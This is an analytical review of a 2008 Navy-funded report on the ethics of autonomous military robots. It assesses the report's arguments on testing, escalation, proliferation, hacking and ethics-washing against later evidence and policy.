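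Richard and colleagues conclude that an army can pass its own tests and still have no good reason to think that the results apply in the field. They think it can still support narrower claims, such as that a robot running a particular software version and guarding a particular depot wrongly fires on fewer than one person in 1,000. The claim would expire after six months, or as soon as anybody changed a sensor. The army would have to keep checking the robot in service, so the decision to deploy it would never be final.

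This is a better plan than a single comparison with a typical soldier, although the gradual rollout that Lin and colleagues also recommend partly achieves the same thing. The evidence for the plan is still mostly theoretical. Richard and colleagues reasoned from published methods without testing any agents, and they acknowledge that classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems. A sentry robot without memory or outside sources of information would also avoid several of them.

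### Robots running amok

Lin and colleagues listed several ways in which robots might escape human control, including malfunction, programming errors, hacking, learning, and building other robots without the same limits. They did not expect robots to be able to build other robots or become radically more intelligent for quite some time. But a robot can also go out of control through a simple mechanical failure, as when one of the SWORDS robots slid down a hill because its motor had burnt out.

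Learning is harder to guard against than a burnt-out motor because anything a robot learns may change its error rate. Suppose an army wants to rule out an error rate of one in 10,000, and its robots learn something new each week. Thirty robots working day and night could complete the 30,000 trials needed in about a week, but by then they would have learned something new and the result would be out of date. The army would have to stop the learning between tests or limit it to skills, such as driving, that have little to do with whom the robot shoots.

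Lin and colleagues also worry about emergent behaviour, which arises from complexity without anyone programming it. Even very simple rules can produce it. Suppose a guard robot fires back at the source of any shot that lands near it, and passes every test when tested alone. If the army puts two of these robots at opposite ends of a street, one stray shot could set them firing at each other, with everyone in the street between them. This could happen without either robot malfunctioning or learning anything. Testers would discover the problem only by testing the robots together, and with ten kinds of robot there are 45 possible pairings of different kinds to test.

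A kill switch would not have helped at Lohatla. According to The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007), an officer reportedly risked her life trying to stop the gun, but the burst lasted an eighth of a second and ended when the ammunition ran out. End-stops, which physically limit how far a gun can turn, might have prevented the deaths whatever had made the gun swing. Armed robots could have similar limits, such as a fixed firing arc or a magazine that holds only a few rounds. These would limit how many people a single fault could kill, and engineers can check a steel stop far more thoroughly than millions of lines of code. A robot with these limits could still shoot the wrong person in front of it.

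## Whether robots make war easier and spread to enemies

Even a robot that passed every test could do harm by making its owners more willing to fight. When soldiers die, their government loses public support, so replacing them with robots makes war less politically damaging. Lin and colleagues take this objection from Peter Asaro, one of their consultants, and from Sparrow and Sharkey, who add that war ought to have terrible consequences so that leaders do not choose it casually. The worry has become standard. Dubber and Lazar (2025) write in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that studies of autonomous weapons by the Red Cross, the United Nations and Human Rights Watch tend to focus on the temptation to use force more readily.

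The objection applies to both remotely piloted aircraft and autonomous robots, because neither puts a soldier in danger. It is somewhat stronger for autonomous robots, since an army can send many more machines if it doesn't need a pilot for each one.

### The report's replies

Lin and colleagues reply that the justice of a war does not depend on the weapons, because robots make no difference to whether a war has a just cause, does more good than harm or comes as a last resort. But the objection is that leaders will start more unjust wars if robots make war easier, and that could be true even if robots don't change which wars are just.

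The reply is also wrong about one of its own conditions. The deaths of a country's own soldiers are part of the harm of a war, so if robots prevent them, a war that would have done more harm than good may become just. That could be welcome. After 18 American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu in 1993, the United States was reluctant to send troops to Africa and did not intervene in the Rwandan genocide the next year. Walsh and Schulzke (2015), in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, describe an argument by Zach Beauchamp and Julian Savulescu that drones would make countries more willing to fight humanitarian wars. The objection therefore depends on the further claim that most of the extra wars would be bad, which is plausible but needs an argument.

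Leaders may also stop thinking of what they are doing as war, and then they won't ask whether it is a last resort. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its bombing of Libya did not amount to "hostilities" requiring approval from Congress, partly because American forces faced little danger.

Lin and colleagues' second reply is that the objection would rule out too much. If we should avoid anything that makes war easier to choose, they argue, we should also give up armour and battlefield medicine and go back to fighting with bayonets.

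A hypothetical example shows how the number of deaths a technology prevents can affect how many wars a government fights. Suppose a government faces ten disputes. It would accept the deaths of 10 of its soldiers to win the first, 20 to win the second, and so on up to 100 for the tenth. If each war would kill 100 of its soldiers, it fights only one. Better armour that prevents a fifth of those deaths reduces them to 80 per war, so the government fights three. Robots that prevent 95% of the deaths reduce them to 5 per war, and the government fights all ten.

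So someone can consistently accept armour and reject robots. But Lin and colleagues are right that the objection also counts somewhat against armour, which causes two extra wars in the example. Whether robots are worse overall depends on how many more wars they cause, which logic alone can't settle. A legislature worried about easy wars could keep robots but insist on voting before drone strikes as well as invasions, rather than going back to bayonets.

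The last reply is that the United States could deter war by building a force so powerful that nobody would risk fighting it. Lin and colleagues admit that this may be unrealistic and may start an arms race, but they note that deterrence has worked "reasonably well" so far with nuclear weapons.

This reply mostly answers a different worry, since other countries' fear of attacking the United States does not stop the United States from attacking them. The reply also gets much weaker once rivals have robots. Nuclear weapons deter because they would kill millions of people, whereas losing robots would only cost an invader money. Walsh and Schulzke mention a similar argument by Metin Gurcan, that aggressors with drones may be hard to intimidate. The defender might then have to threaten something the aggressor values more, such as its cities.

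Sending robots may also show less determination than sending soldiers. Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019) describes war games in which players could send either a crewed B-2 bomber or a similar uncrewed aircraft. Some chose the crewed bomber because it showed "skin in the game", and many teams asked to send both.

Lin and colleagues also conclude from the nuclear comparison that risk-free war is unattainable and that any lowering of the barriers to war may be temporary. This conclusion has held up better. In Ukraine, both sides have enormous numbers of drones, yet both have lost soldiers on a scale Europe had not seen since 1945.

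### Do voters prefer wars without casualties?

Walsh and Schulzke tested the objection on more than 3,000 Americans recruited online. Each participant read one of 12 invented news stories about a planned American attack in Yemen. The stories differed in the means of attack (drones, crewed aircraft or ground troops) and the purpose (fighting terrorists, punishing a threat to oil shipments, stopping mass killings or protecting a government from rebels).

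Drones got more support than ground troops for every purpose, and more than crewed aircraft for every purpose except stopping mass killings. The differences were small, about the same size as the difference between men's and women's support. Walsh and Schulzke conclude that drones might tip a closely divided public towards war but would not make an unpopular war popular.

Even this may be an overestimate, because participants who read that leaders had chosen drones may have inferred something else about the war, such as that it would be unusually dangerous for ground troops. *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (McDonald and Walsh, 2020) therefore includes three more experiments, in which participants read that the weather had determined whether drones or ground troops were used. Support for the attack no longer differed between the two.

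This result counts against the objection, which assumes that voters care a great deal about their own side's casualties. But the soldiers they read about were imaginary, and real deaths may affect them more.

Leaders can also order small attacks without asking voters. Between 2004 and 2018 the United States carried out more than 400 drone strikes in Pakistan, a country it was not at war with. It is hard to imagine it sending soldiers on 400 raids there. Walsh and Schulzke quote the political scientist David Dunn, who wrote that killing suspected terrorists had become easier than arresting them. The Pakistan campaign is better evidence for the objection than any of the surveys, although nobody can know how many of those strikes crewed aircraft would have made.

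### Losing a machine and losing a crew

If leaders send robots more readily, they may also react more calmly to losing them. *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* (Horowitz, Scharre and FitzGerald, 2017) reports a survey by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, that compared the two effects. Participants imagined a territorial dispute. Half answered questions about drones and half about crewed aircraft.

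Of the 259 members of the American public in the CNAS survey, about 52% said they would send drones into the disputed area despite a 50% chance of losing them, and about 42% would send crewed aircraft at the same risk. If the other country sent the aircraft, 72% would shoot down a drone and 45% a crewed plane. If the other country shot down one of their country's drones, 23% would shoot down the next enemy aircraft, crewed or not, compared with 64% if it shot down a crewed plane.

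The two effects oppose each other, and a rough calculation shows how they combine. Suppose that each side's leaders act as the public would, so the percentages can be treated as probabilities, and that every attempt to shoot down an aircraft succeeds.

| For every 1,000 flights proposed | Drones | Crewed aircraft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flights approved | 520 | 420 |
| Aircraft shot down | 374 | 189 |
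| Retaliations | 86 | 121 |

Drones lead to twice as many shootdowns but fewer retaliations. The reduction in retaliations disappears if the military proposes drone flights more than about 1.4 times as often as it would crewed ones, which seems likely when drones are cheap. The calculation is crude, since approving of an action in a survey is very different from ordering it, but it shows that restraint after each incident does not guarantee fewer crises.

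War games give a better idea of how officers would argue about such a loss. In *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022), 28 people with military experience played in seven teams. In every team's scenario, the invented country of Katunia shot down an American surveillance aircraft over a neighbouring ally's territory. Four teams had lost a Predator drone, and the other three had lost a crewed plane and the four people aboard. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response.

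All three teams that lost a crew proposed military strikes, and none of the four that lost a drone did. If three of the seven teams would have proposed strikes whichever aircraft they lost, the chance that those three would be the ones that lost a crew is 1 in 35. In the discussions, a player whose team had lost a drone joked about sending Katunia a bill, while an Army colonel whose team had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off." The drone teams still worried about looking weak, and one proposed fighter escorts for later flights and threatened force if Katunia attacked again.

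Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers, who favoured milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived. Governments have sometimes responded similarly in real crises. Russia publicly ignored it when Turkey shot down one of its drones in October 2015, but after Turkey shot down a Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed rebels and supply convoys that Turkey supported in Syria. In 2019 Iran shot down an American drone worth $130 million, and the United States responded with a cyberattack. President Trump said it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been on board.

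*How drones are altering contemporary warfare* (Dizikes, 2025) gives a more recent example. NATO countries typically try to shoot down Russian drones that enter their airspace, but when three Russian fighter jets flew into Estonia's in September 2025, NATO aircraft only intercepted them. *The Remote Revolution* (Vercesi, 2026) describes a talk in which Lin-Greenberg said that drones make conflicts more frequent but generally less intense. If he is right, the critics whom Lin and colleagues answered correctly predicted that leaders would use force more often but overestimated how badly it would end.

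The restraint may not extend to countries with long-running border disputes, since the 263 Indian participants in the CNAS survey were much more willing than Americans to retaliate for a lost drone. It also depends on nobody dying. When a militia's drone killed three American soldiers in Jordan in January 2024, the United States bombed more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria.

Autonomy could make retaliation even more likely. MIT Better World, a university website, describes a study by Lin-Greenberg in which security experts were more inclined to retaliate for their troops' deaths if a rival's AI had made the mistake than if a human analyst had. He thinks they may have been angry that the rival had let a machine make a life-and-death decision. An army that uses robots to limit a conflict could therefore escalate it if a robot kills the wrong people.

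### How armed drones spread

Lin and colleagues predicted that other nations would eventually copy military robots, as they had copied crossbows and missiles, and that the copies might be used against American forces. Copying would be easier if an enemy obtained an intact robot, which they thought was more likely with ground robots than with aircraft.

The report was right about the spread of military robots, which had already begun when it was published in 2008. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, flew an Iranian-made drone over Israel in 2004. About 100 countries now have access to military drones, according to Dizikes.

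In the best-known capture, in December 2011, Iran obtained an American RQ-170 stealth surveillance drone almost undamaged. Iran said its engineers had taken control of it electronically, while American officials blamed a malfunction. Iran later displayed copies, and in 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone that it said was based on the RQ-170.

Simpler designs have spread much further. Russia bought Shahed attack drones from Iran in 2022 and soon built its own version. In one night in September 2025, it launched more than 800 attack drones and decoys at Ukraine. Lin and colleagues imagined others copying an American invention, but by the end of 2025 the United States had copied Iran's Shahed and sent its version to the Middle East.

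Many users can buy drones instead of copying military robots. Islamic State fighters dropped grenades from shop-bought quadcopters during the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017. Thompson (2026), in *A Surprising Theory About the Future of War*, says that cheap drones give even small groups capabilities that only the most powerful militaries once had. The report's entry on proliferation mentions only nations.

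Ground robots have spread more slowly. In Ukraine they mostly carry supplies, evacuate the wounded and lay mines, and people steer most of them. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade said it had attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv with only ground robots and drones, but assaults without infantry have been rare. Most of the robots that have spread so far are remotely controlled, so the report's forecast about autonomous robots is still largely untested.

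### A ban by one country

Lin and colleagues think that a ban by one country "would not accomplish much except to handicap that nation". This is surely right about a ban on all armed robots. If Ukraine had renounced drones in 2022, it would have lost one of its best means of defence while Russia kept its own drones.

A narrower ban would handicap a country's military much less. A country that forbade machines to choose human targets could keep its missile defences, remotely piloted drones and mine-clearing robots. The handicap would depend on how much better autonomous weapons are at attacking people, which nobody knew in 2008.

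A country can also give up a weapon first and persuade others to follow. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, before any treaty required it, and an international ban followed in 1972. The example supports arguments both for and against acting first. The United States was not noticeably weaker, because it still had nuclear weapons, but the Soviet Union signed the treaty and secretly expanded its own programme.

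Lin and colleagues suggest instead that the United States should develop robots first, because it would then have more leverage to stop their spread and because it holds "the higher moral ground". They acknowledge the difficulty that every nation thinks of itself as moral. Chinese or Russian advisers could make the same argument for their own countries, and if every country accepted it, they would race to build the weapons whose spread each hoped to prevent. Grey and Segerie list such races among the factors that worsen every AI risk, because they create pressure to deploy systems before testing them adequately.

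The admission undermines the moral argument but not the one about leverage. The spread of armed drones has since tested the argument about leverage, and the United States' early lead gave it very little power over which countries got them next. It refused to sell them to most countries, but China sold its own to Iraq, Saudi Arabia and others. Turkey could not buy armed drones from the United States, so it built them and exported them to dozens of countries. In 2020 the United States loosened its export rules.

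### Capture and hacking

Lin and colleagues write that an enemy might capture a robot and reprogram it, and they consider this risk serious enough to be a reason against deployment. They add that earlier weapons needed a human operator, whom an army could attack, while a robot turned against its owners would not have that weak point.

A year after the report was finished, the Wall Street Journal revealed that militants in Iraq had used $26 software to intercept video from Predator drones. The drones had been sending the video without encryption, a much more basic mistake than any the report discusses. The militants could watch the video but could not take control of the drones and turn them on their owners.

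In Ukraine the usual attack on a drone's controls is jamming. Autonomy lets a drone fly without a radio link, but then its own side can't call it back. From 2024 Russian units used another solution, a drone that unwinds a thin optical fibre behind it, and Ukrainian units adopted it too. Radio signals can't jam the fibre, and the pilot keeps control until impact. Jamming is therefore a weaker argument for autonomy than it seemed, at least within the fibre's range.

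Lin and colleagues also worry that an enemy could exploit a "kill switch" for shutting down a robot. The danger depends on what the robot does when it loses contact with its operators. An enemy can jam the stop order to a robot that keeps fighting until ordered to stop, or use the same jammer to disable a robot that stops whenever it loses contact. Stopping is much safer for civilians, so it suits a robot patrolling a town, but an army would be less willing to accept it for a gun defending a ship.

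Dubber and Lazar are not very worried about physical robots that go out of control, because they soon run out of fuel and ammunition. They compare one such robot to an industrial accident, and worry more about software that attacks computer networks and can copy itself. Their argument is more reassuring about one captured robot than about a hacker who corrupts an update for a thousand, because a thousand robots can kill a great many people before their ammunition runs out.

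### What weaker enemies do

Lin and colleagues expected robots to give the United States quicker victories and its enemies "more demoralizing defeats". Desperate enemies might then try harder to get nuclear or biological weapons, or adopt a scorched-earth strategy that also ruined their own people. But in their reply about deterrence, Lin and colleagues said overwhelming force would make enemies give up the idea of war. Some enemies may do so, but the reply doesn't account for those who may become more dangerous instead.

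So far, weaker forces have most often responded by acquiring cheap robots of their own. The Houthis in Yemen began attacking ships in the Red Sea in late 2023, and the US Navy sometimes used missiles costing about $2 million to shoot down drones that cost a small fraction of that. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 small drones into Russia in lorries and used them to attack bombers at several air bases. Cheap drones have often narrowed the gap between rich and poor armies. Lin and colleagues assumed that robots would widen it because they were thinking of machines that cost at least $100,000 each.

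"Autonomous Military Robotics" gives too little weight to its warning that enemies who could not match American forces might expose the public to new kinds of attack. If there are no soldiers to shoot at, an enemy may look for people it can reach, including civilians far from the fighting. Robots would then shift some of the danger of war from soldiers to civilians instead of removing it. Leaders might still start wars too easily if they foresaw fewer military deaths but did not recognize the danger to their cities until the war had begun.

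### Hearts and minds

A lasting peace depends partly on what the defeated people think of the army occupying their country. Lin and colleagues feared that people would be less likely to trust an army that used robots to patrol dangerous streets or enforce a curfew. Winning them over takes diplomacy and personal relationships, which machines could not provide.

A shopkeeper who has seen somebody bury a bomb in the road might tell a soldier who has stopped at his shop every morning for a month. He is less likely to tell a robot, even one that speaks his language perfectly, because he doesn't know who is listening or whether anyone will protect him afterwards. If he says nothing, the army loses information that would have saved the robot and the next civilian to drive past.

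But soldiers don't always win people over, as the Army's 2006 survey showed. A robot that never insulted anyone or kicked in a door for no reason might do better than a bad patrol, though probably still worse than a good one.

No army is publicly known to have patrolled an occupied town with armed ground robots for any length of time, so the closest evidence comes from aerial drones, and it is mixed. *Living Under Drones*, a 2012 report by researchers at Stanford and New York University, drew on more than 130 interviews about drone strikes in Pakistan. People described constant fear, and some avoided gathering in groups. But when the political scientist Aqil Shah interviewed 167 people from North Waziristan, the district where most of the strikes fell, he found little evidence that the strikes had driven people to join militant groups, though people can hate an occupier without taking up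 arms. Neither study interviewed a random sample.

Both studies also concern machines that kill from the air, which nobody expects to win local goodwill. A better test would put robot and human patrols in similar districts and compare how often residents report bombs to each. An army could start with unarmed robots, which would show whether people object to the robots themselves or only to their weapons.

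## How scholars used the report, and the objection to military-funded ethics

Lin and colleagues called their list of 24 issues "only the beginning of a dialogue in robot ethics". Philosophers, UN officials and a think tank have since cited the report. Some cite it for an objection that Lin and colleagues rejected, and one makes much stronger claims for robots than they did.

### Müller's survey of AI ethics

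Readers are most likely to meet a citation of the report in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, the philosopher Vincent Müller's survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In the 2020 text, Müller gives three main arguments against autonomous weapons: they lend themselves to extrajudicial killing, humans no longer bear responsibility for what they do, and they make wars or killings more likely. He then refers readers to pages 73 to 86 of the report, the whole chapter on the 24 issues, for "a detailed list of issues".

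They match his three arguments unevenly. Unclear responsibility is the first issue on the list. The claim that robots make war more likely is there too, but Lin and colleagues reject it and call the position it leads to "dangerously foolish at worst". The 14 pages contain no discussion of extrajudicial killing, in which a state kills someone without legal process. The closest passage is about police robots that might "chase down criminals", and the worry there is that a robot might kill a child by accident. His argument about extrajudicial killing may come more from the later debate about American drone strikes.

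Müller's wording in the encyclopedia is accurate because he promises only a list of issues. But in a shorter version for a handbook, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he dropped those words and put the page numbers directly after the three arguments. Anyone who reads only the handbook will think that Lin and colleagues oppose autonomous weapons on all three grounds.

When Müller revised his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy survey in 2026, he kept the reference to the report and added a 2024 work by Mariarosaria Taddeo. Keeping it is a modest compliment to the report, because he thinks more has probably been published on the subject since his first version than in all the years before. His view of the weapons changed more. In 2020 he wrote that automated weapons were a reality for targets such as ships and tanks, "but not for human combatants". The revised version omits that qualification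 and adds that a total ban "now seems off the cards".

### The National Research Council and the United Nations

In 2010 DARPA asked the US National Academies for a framework for the ethics of new military technologies. The result was the National Research Council's *Emerging and Readily Available Technologies and National Security* (2014), which cites the 2008 report in a footnote on whether autonomous weapons lower the threshold for war. The footnote lists papers by Asaro, Sparrow and Sharkey and adds that they are "also cited in" the 2008 report, so the committee seems to have used that report to find papers. The committee attributed the objection that autonomous weapons lower the threshold to "some analysts" and included none of the replies that Lin and colleagues had made.

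Lin probably influenced the study more than the report did. The committee drew its list of concerns from several sources but names only one, his 2010 article "Ethical Blowback from Emerging Technologies". He also spoke at its first meeting in August 2011 and later reviewed the draft, according to the National Research Council's acknowledgements. Some of the committee's questions closely resemble the report's, such as whether people working near a robot are entitled to know about its risks, and whether it is enough for a robot to do better than humans on average. On the second question, the committee adds that people will blame a robot's autonomy for one bad killing even if it has behaved well for years. An army that meets the report's standard may therefore still fail to persuade the public.

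Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, made much narrower use of the report. Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, cites page 4 of it, along with works by Arkin and Sharkey, when he introduces his definitions. But he adopts the definition used by the Pentagon and Human Rights Watch, which depends on whether a weapon selects and attacks targets by itself. This suited his purpose better, because the report's definition of autonomy would cover a vehicle that maps the sea floor as well as a gun that selects its own targets.

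Heyns's predecessor, Philip Alston, had complained that human rights and humanitarian organisations had left concerns about lethal robots "almost entirely unexamined". Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) quotes his complaint and takes the protection of civilians as its primary concern. Lin and colleagues had also called telling fighters from civilians one of the most urgent problems. That overlap is poor evidence that they influenced Human Rights Watch, because Sharkey and Sparrow had raised the same problem before their 2008 report appeared.

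### An argument for more funding

The report also appealed to people who wanted more autonomous weapons. Carafano (2014), in *Autonomous Military Technology*, a paper for the Heritage Foundation, quotes Lin and colleagues' statement that the goal is a machine that behaves better than humans on the battlefield. He urges Congress to fund research on autonomous systems and limit regulations that would stifle it, but also to insist on morally acceptable missions.

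Carafano leaves out Lin and colleagues' doubts. Two sentences after the passage he quotes, they warn that programming a robot to follow the laws of war may be harder than it first appears, and in their conclusions they call it "much easier said than done". Carafano writes that it is "already possible" and infers that autonomous systems will pose no new ethical dilemma, although Lin and colleagues had just listed 24 issues.

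### What the authors did next

Lin and colleagues soon reused the report in their 2009 paper, *Robots in War*, which opens with nearly the same words and credits the same two Navy awards. They made small changes, such as saying that they did not want to "limit" research, where the report had said "encumber", and added that their discussion could apply to any nation's robots. Lin now listed the US Naval Academy as a second affiliation. The next chapter in the volume, by the physicist Jürgen Altmann, was about preventive arms control for uncrewed military vehicles.

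The three then edited *Robot Ethics*, a collection from MIT Press that the Online Ethics Center dates to 2011. One of its seven parts is about war, and others cover law, sex, medical care and rights, so a law article, *Automated Warfare*, is misleading when it calls military robotics the book's main focus. The title of Asaro's chapter on law, "A Body to Kick, but Still No Soul to Damn", plays on the remark about corporations that the 2008 report had quoted. In 2017, Lin and Abney edited a second volume with Ryan Jenkins, which Müller calls a standard collection. Its subtitle begins with autonomous cars, and Lin had by then written a lot about how such cars should behave in an accident. The Navy's commission thus helped start a field that soon became mostly civilian.

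Lin was still working on military robots in April 2015, when he spoke to a UN meeting of experts in Geneva about the right to life and the Martens clause, a provision in the laws of war that appeals to the principles of humanity and the public conscience. His topic was close to the objection about human dignity, which he and his co-authors had dismissed in 2008 as a slippery-slope fallacy. By 2015 he evidently thought the objection deserved a proper discussion.

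### Ethicists as cover

Sharkey warned in 2007 that armies might point to the ethicists and scientists working on these problems as a reason to go ahead, without any real plan to deal with the risks. Lin and colleagues include this concern among their 24 issues. They say in the preface that the Navy was paying for the report, but they don't mention it when they raise this concern.

They answer that an army would benefit from taking ethics seriously, so it has a reason to be sincere. They also suggest two ways to catch an insincere army. Outsiders could look at how much it spends on ethics research, and it would be "readily apparent" if it ignored the experts' advice. They concede that the insincerity might be discovered too late for the people harmed.

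Spending on ethics is a poor test of an army's sincerity because Sharkey's worry was that armies would pay for ethics as cover. Suppose that 90% of armies that mean to follow ethical advice fund ethicists, and that 80% of armies that only want cover do too. If we start by assuming that an army is equally likely to be either kind, learning that it funds ethicists raises the probability that it is sincere from 50% to only 53%.

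Very low spending would be more informative, since a sincere army would presumably spend a reasonable amount. By that test, the Pentagon's commitment looks weak, although funding continued after 2008 with the Navy's $7.5 million project on moral competence and DARPA's ASIMOV contracts. If all seven ASIMOV contracts were worth $8 million, like the one awarded to CoVar, they would total $56 million, or about 0.4% of the $13.4 billion the Pentagon requested for autonomous systems in the 2026 budget year alone. The Human Genome Project set aside 3% to 5% of its budget for ethical, legal and social questions.

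We would learn more from whether an army follows advice, but that is much harder to observe than Lin and colleagues suppose. In their third conclusion, they complain that secrecy probably surrounds much of the work on military robots. An army could therefore ignore advice without anyone outside noticing. Much of the advice is also so general that it would be hard to tell whether an army had ignored it. The Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons required realistic testing, which Lin and colleagues had called for, but any competent engineer would have asked for that anyway.

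The DARPA study provides evidence for both sides. DARPA commissioned it partly because privacy concerns had caused difficulties for some of its earlier programmes, which suggests it wanted to avoid trouble. The committee expected sceptics to accuse the Defense Department of maintaining "a veneer of concern" and said it did not share that view. The committee's statement alone proves little, since DARPA was paying for the study. But the committee also heard from Altmann and from an official of the International Committee of the Red Cross, and DARPA would have been unwise to fund a study that consulted them if it had wanted only reassurance.

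Müller's handbook chapter is closer to Sharkey's view. He writes that businesses, the military and some public administrations tend to "just talk" and do some "ethics washing" to keep a good public image and continue as before. He gives no military example. In the 2026 encyclopedia entry, he notes that large AI companies typically had ethics or safety committees but dismantled most of them in the 2020s, so even a sincere commitment may not last.

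Carafano's paper comes closest to what Sharkey predicted, although he was writing for a think tank rather than an army. He used ethicists' work to argue that the military should proceed, and left out the difficulties they had found. Lin and colleagues could not have prevented this by being more sincere, but they might have made it harder by putting their warning in the same sentence as their goal. They also ended the report by urging people to face these questions before "irrational public fears" or accidents hold up research, which makes the report easy to read as an attempt to keep the research going.

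### The case against a halt

The most cautious response to the 24 issues would be to follow the precautionary principle, which, as Lin and colleagues describe it, would slow or halt research until someone has dealt with the possible catastrophic risks. They accept that this may be right for some technologies but give two reasons against it for military robotics. Many of the problems do not seem imminent, so ethicists can study them while engineers carry on. Caution is also "inherently in tension" with the way engineers and military planners work.

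The second reason is weak. A halt would be hard to obtain because planners are in a hurry, but it could still be right.

The first assumes that it will be possible to stop later. Heyns, who called for a collective pause, gives a good reason to doubt this. He writes that people know little about a weapon's risks before it exists, but once it does, its availability and the power of vested interests may prevent effective control. He took the point from David Collingridge's book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Heyns's examples are aeroplanes and drones, which armies first used for surveillance, ruling out attacks. If he is right, the problems may become imminent only when it is too late to do much about them.

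Carafano thinks armed forces will probably never face a single yes-or-no choice about autonomous systems, because autonomous features will arrive gradually, with the ability to attack particular people coming last. He finds this reassuring, but it also counts against waiting. Lin and colleagues left open that the precautionary principle might "someday" need serious consideration, and if Carafano is right, no particular day will stand out as the time to consider it.

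Heyns wanted countries to suspend the testing of these weapons as well as their use, but without tests nobody could find out whether a robot does better than a soldier. Halting only deployment would avoid this problem, and Lin and colleagues come close to accepting such a halt. They call lengthy testing and a gradual rollout a "moral minimum", and write that it may be immoral to deploy robots that fail their tests. They differ from Heyns mostly about who should decide when the robots are ready. Under the report's plan an army could decide for itself, while Heyns wanted governments to agree on international rules first.

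### What the consultants came to think

Seven months after the report's release, Asaro, one of its three consultants, founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control with Sharkey, Sparrow and Altmann. According to Heyns, the committee was formed to promote a ban on autonomous weapons. In his 2012 article "On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems", Asaro argued that nobody should delegate the decision to kill to a machine. By 2015 he was using *Scientific American* to call for a ban.

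The other two consultants, Allen and Wallach, moved in the same direction but more cautiously. In "Framing Robot Arms Control" (2013), they discussed how hard it would be to define an autonomous action and to verify what a rapidly changing machine can do, but they still proposed a first step towards limiting weapons that can initiate lethal force. Wallach also proposed that the US president declare such weapons wrong in themselves, as poison and biological weapons are.

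All three consultants had published in favour of limits by the time Carafano quoted the report in 2014. This counts against the crudest version of Sharkey's worry, that military money buys ethicists' silence. It doesn't answer his actual objection, because people could still quote the report whatever its consultants later said.

Arkin stayed closest to the report. In 2015 he argued that calling for a ban was premature, because robots could reduce civilian casualties. As an alternative to a ban, he had supported a moratorium on deploying autonomous weapons until they could meet international standards. He and Asaro agreed that armies should not use these weapons yet, but disagreed about whether better software could ever make them acceptable. Better software might prevent the weapons from killing the wrong people, but Asaro held that a machine should not decide whom to kill even if it never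 made a mistake.

### Issues that moved into other fields

Some of the 24 issues, most clearly robot rights, now belong mainly to debates that have little to do with war. Lin and colleagues doubted that the question of robot rights would arise soon and thought the only way to rule it out was to build robots with nothing but a "slave morality". Müller's 2020 survey had a section called "Rights for Robots", but in the 2026 revision he covers the subject under moral status and notes that it is also moving into work on superintelligence.

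He also reports a trend towards the view that only sentient things, those that can feel, have moral status. On this view, the report's guarantee fails. A guard dog doesn't choose what it guards, but its owner can still wrong it by beating it. If a robot could suffer, denying it any choice of goals would not remove our obligations to it, and might even make its treatment worse. Some philosophers therefore want a moratorium on research that might create artificial consciousness, applying the precautionary principle to an issue that Lin and colleagues considered too speculative to dwell on.

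They expected police to adopt military robots, and this has partly happened. In 2016, police in Dallas killed a gunman with explosives carried by a remote-controlled robot. In 2022, San Francisco's supervisors approved a policy allowing police to kill with robots, then reversed it a week later. The National Research Council considered how American police use military systems and found most of the questions about civil liberties still open. The wider privacy debate is now mostly about companies and governments that collect personal data, and robots are only one of their sources.

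Lin and colleagues feared that robots might set off a new space race, which would militarise space, leave debris in orbit and waste money. Abney, one of those colleagues, followed this up with a piece on robots and space ethics for the 2017 collection, and in 2024 he and Lin published a report with others on cyberattacks in outer space. Research on coordination among robots became the study of swarms, which now has a large technical literature. In 2011 the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh argued that the ethics of military robotics should cover doctrines and swarms as well as individual machines.

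Later evidence counts against the report's view of dependence on robots. Lin and colleagues doubted that surgeons would lose important skills by relying on robots, because calculators had not destroyed people's ability to do arithmetic. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* that after Polish doctors began using AI in some colonoscopies, they got worse at the ones they did without it, finding precancerous growths in 22.4% of them, down from 28.4%. Something else may have changed over the same months, but the fall is large enough to matter to patients. The armed forces have also worried about relying too much on technology. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable satellite navigation. An infantry unit that always sends a robot into a building first could likewise lose the skill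 of entering without one.

"Comfort" robots for soldiers seem to have drawn the least interest. Müller treats sex robots as a civilian matter and asks whether they deceive their users or encourage them to see other people as objects. Lin and colleagues had suggested that such robots might spare women the forced prostitution seen in past wars, though they doubted that armies needed the robots. Their suggestion assumes that soldiers commit sexual violence because they lack sex. The political scientist Dara Kay Cohen, who studied civil wars, found that armed groups that recruited by force committed more rape, and argued that gang rape created bonds among fighters who were strangers. If she is right, a robot would do little to prevent such rape.

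## Which recommendations reached government policy

Lin and colleagues ended their report with eight conclusions about what those who build, buy and regulate military robots should do next. The table pairs each conclusion with the closest official action.

| Conclusion in 2008 | Closest official action |
| --- | --- |
| Aim for robots that act at least as ethically as soldiers | The Pentagon requires realistic tests, but no comparison with soldiers |
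| Test rigorously and don't rush | Directive 3000.09 (2012) sets testing rules; the Pentagon halved its independent testing office in 2025 |
| Balance secrecy with disclosure | Congress requires yearly reports on approved autonomous weapons |
| Consider hybrid programming and define a "warrior code of ethics" | The Navy and DARPA fund research, but no rule covers how to program a robot |
| Use the laws of war and rules of engagement as an interim standard | The Pentagon places these duties on the people who use the weapon |
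| Clarify who is responsible | UN guiding principles (2019) keep responsibility with humans |
| Develop ways to assess risk | The same UN principles call for risk assessments |
| Solve discrimination or work around it | The Pentagon reviews weapons that target people more strictly than most that target objects |

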